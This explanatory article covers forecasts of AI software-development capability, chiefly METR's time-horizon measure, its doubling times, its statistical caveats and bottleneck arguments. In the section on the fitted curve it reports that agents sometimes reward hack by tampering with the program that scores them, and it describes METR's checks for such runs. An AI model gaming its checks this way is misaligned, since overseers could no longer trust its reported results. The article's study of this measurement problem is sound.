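# Forecasting AI capability from current performance: context length, unseen problems and task complexity

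## What is forecast, and from what measurements

AI capability forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Many concern how soon language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will develop software without a human programmer. Company heads make such forecasts in interviews, research institutes derive them from data, and platforms such as Metaculus collect them from many forecasters.

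Software gets this attention partly because a computer can check much of the work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave that reason at Davos in January 2026, in a discussion that the World Economic Forum published. He said that a prediction in natural science may need an experiment to confirm it, which takes longer. Another reason, from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is that models that are good at coding and AI research could help build their successors.

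### The systems and their tests

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including instructions, documents, code and its own earlier output. Some windows hold a million tokens, which Amodei compared to days of human learning in an early 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

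Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programming suits this stage because running tests produces a score. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model can keep what it learns on a job only in its context window or in notes it can reread.

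A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) contrasts older tools, which only completed a programmer's line, with coding agents, which break a goal into parts, call compilers and debuggers, run the code and revise it. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a test result measures the model and scaffold together.

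Most of the measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020, and by 2024 several models had passed 86%, with human experts at roughly 90%. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that models have solved nearly all the problems they can and their scores no longer distinguish strong systems. Scores can also rise because test problems have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination.

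*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The time horizon has no fixed ceiling, so it can keep growing as long as testers can supply longer tasks. Its doubling time has become the most quoted number in the field.

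### Four levels of autonomous development

"Developing software autonomously" covers work that differs in size by a factor of many thousands. Four levels are distinct enough for an outsider to check whether a system has reached them.

| Level | Example | Human working time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | Convert a list of dates to another time zone | Minutes | Tests that the model has not seen pass |
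| Fixing a reported bug | Find out why some invoices are wrong and correct the code | An hour to a day or two | A test that failed now passes, and the old tests still do |
| Building a feature | Let customers split a payment between two cards | Several days | Acceptance tests pass, and the maintainers merge the code |
| Running a project | Keep a payment service reliable and extend it | Months or years | Users, faults and costs over the whole period |

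The checks get slower and less mechanical further down, and the instructions get vaguer. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) bases a similar scale on how vague the instructions are, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. An agent at its third level turns a technical goal, such as adding a caching layer, into a plan of code changes. An agent at its fourth level receives only a broad mandate, such as keeping the payment service reliable, and must also work out the goals.

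The last level covers by far the widest range. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, from Second Thoughts, compares projects at two start-ups its writer founded, the first of them with others. The first project became Google Docs. Three people built the initial version in four months, about one person-year of work, and could keep the whole system in their heads. The second, Scalyr, was a service for analysing log data that took about 100 person-years. That work included finding one change that would remove a whole category of faults, and steering a redesign over several years after the largest customer left. He says that the habits that sufficed for the first project would often have got in the way on the second. One person's experience is weak evidence for a general law, but it is a good reason not to treat all projects as the same size.

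*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user, and treats it as a design decision that need not match the agent's capability. Because even a weak agent can be left to run unattended, a claim to have reached one of the four levels must show both that nobody stepped in and that the result passed the check. The column of working times is also only a rough guide. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) argues that human completion time mixes the difficulty of a task with differences in ability between the people who were timed.

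### How a forecast slides from one level to another

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he then said that programmers would still decide what the app is for, its overall design and how it fits with other people's code, and would judge whether a design is secure. His forecast was about who writes the lines of code. It doesn't correspond to any of the four levels, because AI could write 90% of the lines while a human requests each function separately. Within days Fortune (2025) was presenting the forecast as a threat to thousands of jobs.

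Amodei has complained about this reading. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview he laid out the steps that he thinks people run together:

1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. Models write all of them.
3. Models do 90% of the tasks of a software engineer from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. Models do all of today's tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

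He called the first "a very weak criterion" after his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that compilers already write all the lines that a machine executes, and nobody counts that as automating the engineer. Individuals can reach the second step and keep their jobs. In January 2026, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon said that AI wrote 100% of his code (Fortune, 2026).

That same month, at Davos, Amodei himself made a forecast further up the list. He said models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, which is somewhere around steps three and four. Fortune (2026), in a round-up of the meeting, reported him as saying that engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete, which is step five. In late February, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reported a forecast by the creator of Claude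 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the job title itself could be gone by the end of the year. This is a different claim again, because the title could disappear even if the same people kept doing the same work. Anyone scoring these statements has to check the original wording of each one.

### Two forms of argument

Behind most of the dates lies one of two arguments. The first extends a trend:

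1. A measure has grown at a given rate.
2. The rate will hold.
3. A system that reaches a certain value on the measure has the capability.
4. So the capability arrives on the date when the extended line crosses that value.

Forecasters usually state the first two premises and leave the third unspoken, although it can move the date by years. The Second Thoughts essay makes it explicit. When its author wrote, in 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about two hours, and he held that software engineering would not be fully automated until AI could lead projects of 100 person-years, or 200,000 working hours. That is between 16 and 17 doublings. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months the line gets there around the start of 2035; at the four months that more recent data suggested, in the early 2030s. Other forecasters set the bar at one month of work, on the theory that an agent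 able to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them for a month can apply the same skills to a job of any length. From two hours, one month is only six or seven doublings away. At seven months each, the lower bar brings the date forward by about six years, and not one data point has changed. (The starting value was itself moving. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which was above the trend.)

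The other argument names a bottleneck, an ability or resource whose shortage is said to hold back the capability whatever else improves:

1. Systems fail at the task for lack of X.
2. X will, or will not, be supplied by a given date.
3. So the capability will, or will not, arrive by that date.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gives this role to continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job while doing it, as a human employee does. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, gives it to context, meaning both the size of the context window and what goes into it.

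The argument is stronger when it predicts that a capability will not arrive. If X is necessary and nobody supplies it, the capability does not arrive. Predicting that the capability will arrive once X is supplied also requires that nothing else is missing, which a forecaster can seldom know in advance. Opponents can dispute that X is necessary or that nobody will supply it, and Amodei disputed both in the interview with Patel. He argued that coding agents do not need to learn on the job, because reading the code base into the context window gives them what a new employee would take months to absorb. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

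The two arguments disagree about the trend's second premise, that the rate will hold. Someone who names a bottleneck is giving a reason why it will not. The usual reply is that earlier obstacles were overcome and the trend continued. Amodei gave this reply at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he recalled the objections of 2019 and put his confidence in the extended trend at 70 or 80 percent. That record is some evidence that the trend will continue, but it cannot show that the next obstacle is of the same kind as the last.

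### One bug report, from complaint to fix

Three bottlenecks recur in forecasts about software: context length, unseen problems and task complexity. An invented example shows how each could make an agent fail at an ordinary second-level job.

Suppose a retailer in New York receives a complaint that some invoices dated 31 March charge a tax rate that only took effect on 1 April. The retailer's code base has two million lines, which is 20 million tokens at about ten tokens a line. An agent with a context window of one million tokens cannot read everything, so it has to search.

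The agent first reproduces the fault by writing a test that fails for the same reason as the invoices. Google has an agent just for this step, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. Orders placed after eight in the evening fail and earlier ones pass. The agent traces the calculation and finds that the invoice uses the date in New York, while the tax module gets the date in universal time from a shared function. In universal time, it is already 1 April. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review.

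Context length could cause the agent to fail when it makes the edit. The quickest repair is to make the shared function return the New York date, but a nightly accounting job elsewhere in the code base calls the same function and needs universal time. If the search never brought that job's code into the context window, the agent breaks the job without any sign of trouble. This can happen even if the code is in the window, because a model's usable context, the length of input up to which it still performs the task well, is often shorter than the window.

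Now suppose the retailer wrote its tax rules in its own small language, in which a date range excludes its last day. This is an unseen problem, meaning that neither it nor anything closely resembling it appears in the training data. The agent may write a rule that would be correct in any common language but is wrong in this one. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) describes a study in which an MIT-led team counts such cases among the obstacles to autonomous software engineering. In IBM's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, team member Alex Gu says that rare languages and specialised libraries force a model to extrapolate, which is often harder than repeating code similar to its training data.

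A repair is more complex when it has several parts that depend on each other. The retailer may also have to recalculate the invoices it has sent, refund customers and pass corrected totals to the accounts, in that order and only once. The agent might be able to do each part separately, but if it starts by wrongly attributing the fault to rounding, every later step builds on that mistake and the refunds will be wrong.

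An agent could also fail for a reason that no improvement on these three would fix. For example, the finance department may have agreed in a meeting to leave issued invoices alone, without anyone writing it down. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* stresses this kind of knowledge, which experienced staff have but the code does not contain. In all these cases the agent could submit a patch that passes its own test, so a forecaster cannot tell from the failure rate alone which bottleneck was responsible.

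### What makes a forecast scorable

Someone other than the forecaster can score a forecast only if it gives a date, a measure, a threshold and a probability. Amodei's March 2025 statement gave a date (three to six months) and a threshold (90%), but no clear measure and no probability.

"The code" could mean all code in the world or only Anthropic's, and it could include everything a model writes or only what engineers merge into a shared code base. A little over seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it charitably as a claim about Anthropic. Relying partly on private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. If single-use scripts are also counted, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The forecast therefore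 failed or roughly came true depending on which code is counted, which nobody had specified beforehand. Amodei later said it had happened "at least at some places".

The missing probability matters as much. The Redwood author had to guess one, and read the statement as about 65% confidence that the threshold would be reached within six months. With a probability, a miss can be scored. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happened. After a miss, a sceptic who had given that outcome 80% would score log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, higher than a forecaster who had given it 35%. The second half of Amodei's statement, that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code, can't be scored, because "may" is compatible with every outcome.

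A forecast about bug fixing that met all four conditions might read as follows. With 70% probability, by 31 December 2027, a publicly sold agent will fix at least 80% of 200 bug reports, filed in private code bases after its release, without help and to the satisfaction of the maintainers who merge the fixes. This forecast is clumsy and also narrow, since an agent could meet it and still be years from running Scalyr. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms have to narrow a question in this way before they can resolve it, and that the narrower target is easier to hit, which probably makes the platforms' dates for general AI earlier than those of expert surveys with broader definitions.

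## Extending a performance trend to a date

Most trend forecasts about software extend one measure, METR's time horizon. METR starts with how long humans take to complete tasks, uses those times to compute a single number for each model, and then fits a line through the numbers. Some choices in this process move the forecast date by weeks and others by years.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

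METR begins with a set of tasks that a program can score. The original set, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

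METR then times skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists as they do the tasks. For the original set it used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no successful attempt, its researchers estimate the time.

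Agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the human time for the task. The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

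$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% success, the bracketed term is one quarter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or $\beta$ = 0.87 in these formulas, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Individual models can be far from this average. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon was nearly five hours at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost eleven to one.

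A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent may reliably solve some of them and reliably fail others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

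In the last step METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\ln h = a + b \cdot \text{date}$$

The doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$. For models from 2019 to early 2025 it was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

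### From the line to a date

If the horizon is $H_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, the wait for a horizon of $H$ is:

$$D \cdot \log_2 (H / H_0)$$

METR (2026) estimated in March that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, nearly 14 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach it. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 27 months, until May 2028. At four months per doubling, it takes 15 months, until May 2027. At 89 days, METR's figure for models released since 2024, it takes 11 months, until January 2027.

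The starting value is uncertain too. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. The table shows how long it would take to reach a 167-hour horizon from each of these values.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
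|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 35 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| 7 hours 11 minutes | 32 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 12 hours | 27 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 66 hours | 9 months | 5 months | 4 months |

Leaving out the public tasks lowers the starting value by 40%, but at four months per doubling this delays the date by only three months. Slowing the rate from four months per doubling to seven delays it by more than eleven months. At the four-month rate, an error in the starting value would cause that much delay only if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were about a seventh of METR's estimate. An error in the starting value shifts the date by the same number of months for any target, while an error in the rate adds up with every doubling. The rate therefore matters far more than the latest model's exact score for distant targets, such as a project of 100 person-years.

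The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, so a month-long horizon was about seven doublings away at 80%, compared with four at 50%. The difference adds more than a year even at the four-month rate. Some work needs higher reliability still. With the average slope, the formula converts a 50% horizon of 12 hours into a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes, but that number is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones, and its entire set has fewer than 300 tasks.

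### How the measurements changed

The 2025 paper extended the trend line to tasks that take a working month and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Its result for OpenAI's o3, 110 minutes, was well above the long-run trend, which suggested that this projection was too slow. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A window of a year or less includes only a few leading models, so one strong release can shift the estimate considerably.

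In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 that were at least eight hours long, up from 14 in the original set. On the new set, METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, compared with 165 days on the old set for the same period. The trend became steeper because the estimates for existing models changed, not because AI progress had sped up. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

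The 89-day figure comes from the same revision. It covers only models since 2024, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. The old tasks gave 109 days. Over the whole period since 2019, with the old estimates used for the earliest models, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. So a forecaster can take 89, 131 or 196 days from one publication, depending on when they think the current trend began.

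In March METR corrected a mistake in the fit. The software had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at a doubling time of four months.

A bigger difficulty was that METR was running out of hard tasks. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. To find a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. METR's David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above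 16 hours were unreliable. It also said that the figures it published in June were not robust.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes tasks that take humans far longer than the old ones did, and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. The new doubling time is reportedly about 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.6, that rate gives a month-long horizon in spring 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper.

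### How good the human times are

All of this depends on how long the tasks take humans, which METR has mostly estimated rather than measured for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR found that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, the longest recorded task lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this lowered those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

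A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. On problems from METR's own code base, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, because the people it hires come to each task without background. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that these people are a very small and biased sample.

That is a fair objection to reading "12 hours" literally, but it weakens the trend much less. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, which lowers the trend line without changing the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, had horizons of 60 and 320 minutes in Time Horizon 1.1, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. If METR had overestimated the length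 of tasks near 320 minutes by 50% but been right about those near 60 minutes, the true doubling time would be 4.9 months.

This may already have happened. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from public code bases, it got a doubling time of around 70 days, half of what its own tasks gave for models of the same period. The SWE-bench task lengths were estimates of how long a maintainer who knows the code would need. METR suspects that these estimates understate the time for easy tasks more than for hard ones, which would exaggerate the difference in length between them and make progress look too fast.

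ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them as evidence that a task is longer raised horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a bias that might change the doubling time. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they would for an average professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

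### What the fitted curve assumes

On a logistic curve, success is almost certain for very short tasks and falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Real agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. Because the curve gives such failures almost no probability, a few of them are enough to flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

METR showed that improving a model's results can lower its estimated 50% horizon. When it changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as high. One of these curves came from survival statistics and treats an agent's failure like a death. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models gave the best predictions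 on tasks left out of the fit.

*How to game the METR plot* gives the early example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR first estimated that the model would succeed on 50% of tasks lasting 59 minutes. Claude had succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, so its 50% point ought to be higher than 59 minutes. But it had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

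The method also requires each doubling of task length to add about the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026 Fithian found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a range of almost four doublings. If a model needs only a slight improvement to cross that range, its horizon rises quickly with little gain in ability. The best models crossed most of the range between GPT-4 in March 2023, at about four minutes, and o1 in December 2024, at about 40. A trend line that begins in 2023 would then be too steep to predict progress on tasks of several hours.

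There are few tasks at the top of the scale, so each one strongly affects the estimate. The drop from 12 hours to about 7 when METR excludes public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research problems in the current set. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one of these problems, training a small chat model, which Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and attributes the difference to the small number of tasks.

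METR's rulings on cheating can also affect the estimate. Agents sometimes reward hack, meaning they get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that checks it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to re-score them. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may underrate an agent that could have solved the task honestly. The choice hardly matters on short tasks, because there are plenty of them, but a few decisions about 20-hour tasks could move the estimate for a leading model by hours.

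Finally, the method works only if the time a task takes people predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR drops a benchmark from its main comparison if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly follow working hours. Even where the method works, its results differ by domain. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. That is five to seven doublings, or a lag of about two years at the four-month rate.

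### Whether the growth is exponential

Extending a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that growth is exponential. METR also fitted linear and hyperbolic curves to the data up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than the exponential. It rejected the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, because such a curve looks exponential at first, so until growth slows, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

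*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) nevertheless fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to METR's horizons and concludes that its steepest point has already passed. A simple sigmoid that rises from zero is steepest at half its ceiling. The longest horizon measured by the end of 2025 was GPT-5.2's, at about six hours, so if the steepest point had passed by then, the ceiling could not be much above 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that value within two months. Its wide confidence interval left some doubt, but Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more, and growth continued on the longer tasks of November. That sigmoid now looks wrong. A slowdown at a much higher level remains possible, but the horizons measured so far are of little help in predicting where it would come.

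Growth could also be faster than exponential. The argument is that a system which can do anything a human can do has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite, and a quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The doublings would have to get shorter. Suppose the next one takes four months and each after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all of them, however many there are, is then:

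$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the one before, the total is 80 months. METR's horizon measurements are so noisy that it is hard to tell 5% from 10%, but the resulting end dates are more than three years apart. The same problem affects the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. METR notes that changing a single parameter, which governs how the difficulty of successive doublings grows, can move that model's date for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

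The choice of curve matters less for forecasts only a few doublings ahead. If the doubling time stays at four months, 3.8 doublings take about 15 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, they take about 13. The gap between the forecasts becomes serious for projects that would take people years.

### Measures built from model scores

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, and it gets worse as models improve. *BRIDGE* (2026) avoids most of it by inferring how hard a task is from which models can solve it. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. In its usual form, model $i$ solves task $j$ with a probability of:

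$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The fit finds an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $b$ for each task, while $a$ measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. No human times go into this step. *BRIDGE* (2026) then shows that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

$$b = c + d \ln t$$

Once $c$ and $d$ are known from timed tasks, the difficulty of any new task can be used to estimate how long it would take a human. A model has a 50% chance of success on tasks whose difficulty $b$ equals its ability $\theta$, so its time horizon $h$ is given by $\ln h = (\theta - c)/d$. Calculated this way, the horizon doubles about every six months, which is close to METR's long-run figure.

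This agreement makes it less likely that the trend is an accident of METR's own tasks. It can't establish how long the hardest tasks take people, because *BRIDGE* still needs enough human-timed tasks to fit the line and assumes that the line stays straight for harder ones. The method also risks circularity, because if models happen to be good at a kind of work that takes people days, *BRIDGE* will assign that work a short human time.

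The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies a similar statistical model to whole benchmarks and doesn't use human times. It gives each AI model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit the published results. Not every AI model has to take every benchmark. If some have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results link the two, and the index can keep rising after the old benchmark is saturated.

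The index is harder to turn into a date, because a point on it doesn't correspond to an amount of work. Forecasters get around this by relating index scores to METR horizons and extending both. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeed much more often on benchmark tasks of the same length, so a conversion that is accurate for METR's tasks may be wrong for a company's daily work.

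The index is more useful for checking whether the rate of progress is changing. Epoch estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. By these measures, the rate of progress has recently held steady or increased slightly.

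METR found a much larger change inside Anthropic, where it examined internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that with public models alone one could still argue that the rate was unchanged apart from a single jump at Mythos, but thinks the internal models rule this out. A forecaster who follows only public releases might therefore notice an acceleration months late.

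The 1.9 figure warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't check this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also looked for obstacles to progress over the next 12 months and found no major ones in algorithms, computing power or data. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

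## How a bottleneck is identified and given a date

To get a date from a bottleneck, a forecaster first has to show that a particular shortage holds systems back, and then estimate when it will end. Analysts look for bottlenecks by reading failed runs, comparing tasks with different features, and supplying whatever seems to be missing. Only the last method tests whether the shortage causes the failures.

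### Reading failed runs

Logs record every command an agent ran and every reply it got, so an analyst can often see where a run went wrong. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR randomly sampled failed runs by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 1106 from November 2023 and o1 from December 2024, and assigned each run a single cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
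| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Early abandonment includes runs in which the agent submitted an answer without checking it, often before it had looked at all the relevant code.

The table gives shares of failures, and o1 failed less often. On HCAST, the group that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, GPT-4 1106 failed about 70% of the time and o1 about 46%. If the sampled runs are typical of that group, GPT-4 failed by repeating actions in about 27 of every 100 attempts and o1 in about 3, while early abandonment rose from 18 to 23 in 100, much less than the doubling in the table. METR adds that o1's failures came from harder tasks, since it had solved many of the easier ones.

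METR takes the fall in repetition as evidence that models have become better at adapting to mistakes. That is probably right, but the two models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, while the scaffold for o1 had the model propose six commands at each step, score each twice and run the best. This could reduce repetition even if the model had not improved.

Reading through a model's runs shows which kinds of failure happen and roughly how often. It can't show that a run would have succeeded without a given failure, because the run may have had other causes of failure that weren't recorded. Similar results can also have different causes. One job in METR's code base was to write simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer needed five minutes and an outside contractor needed an hour and a half, while models never succeeded in about 30 attempts. Based on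 all the jobs in this test, METR thought that contractors often didn't know the tools, whereas models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real code base.

### Comparing tasks

In the same paper, METR also looked for features that make tasks hard for agents regardless of length. It checked its longer tasks for 16 properties that it expected to make real work harder than a test, such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, and no way to check an answer during the run. A task's "messiness" score is the number of these properties it has. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR thinks that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

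METR then compared the success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

This is a correlation, and METR gives reasons to be careful with it. Messy tasks also tend to be long, and there were very few short, messy tasks to compare them with. METR chose the properties partly because it expected them to trouble current models, so the score may exaggerate the effect and may work less well for much older or newer models. A developer also can't use the score to determine which of the 16 properties to work on.

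Whether agents improve more slowly on messy tasks matters more for a forecast. METR found no sign that they do. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy half. At that pace, the 8-percentage-point drop in success for each point of messiness equals about six months of progress. If the relationship held beyond the range METR measured, a task with a messiness score of 9 would be nearly three years behind an average one.

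A constant lag like this changes a forecast much less than a slower trend does. In METR's example, a bottleneck that halves o1's horizon adds 0.6 years to the wait for a one-month horizon, while one that doubles the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

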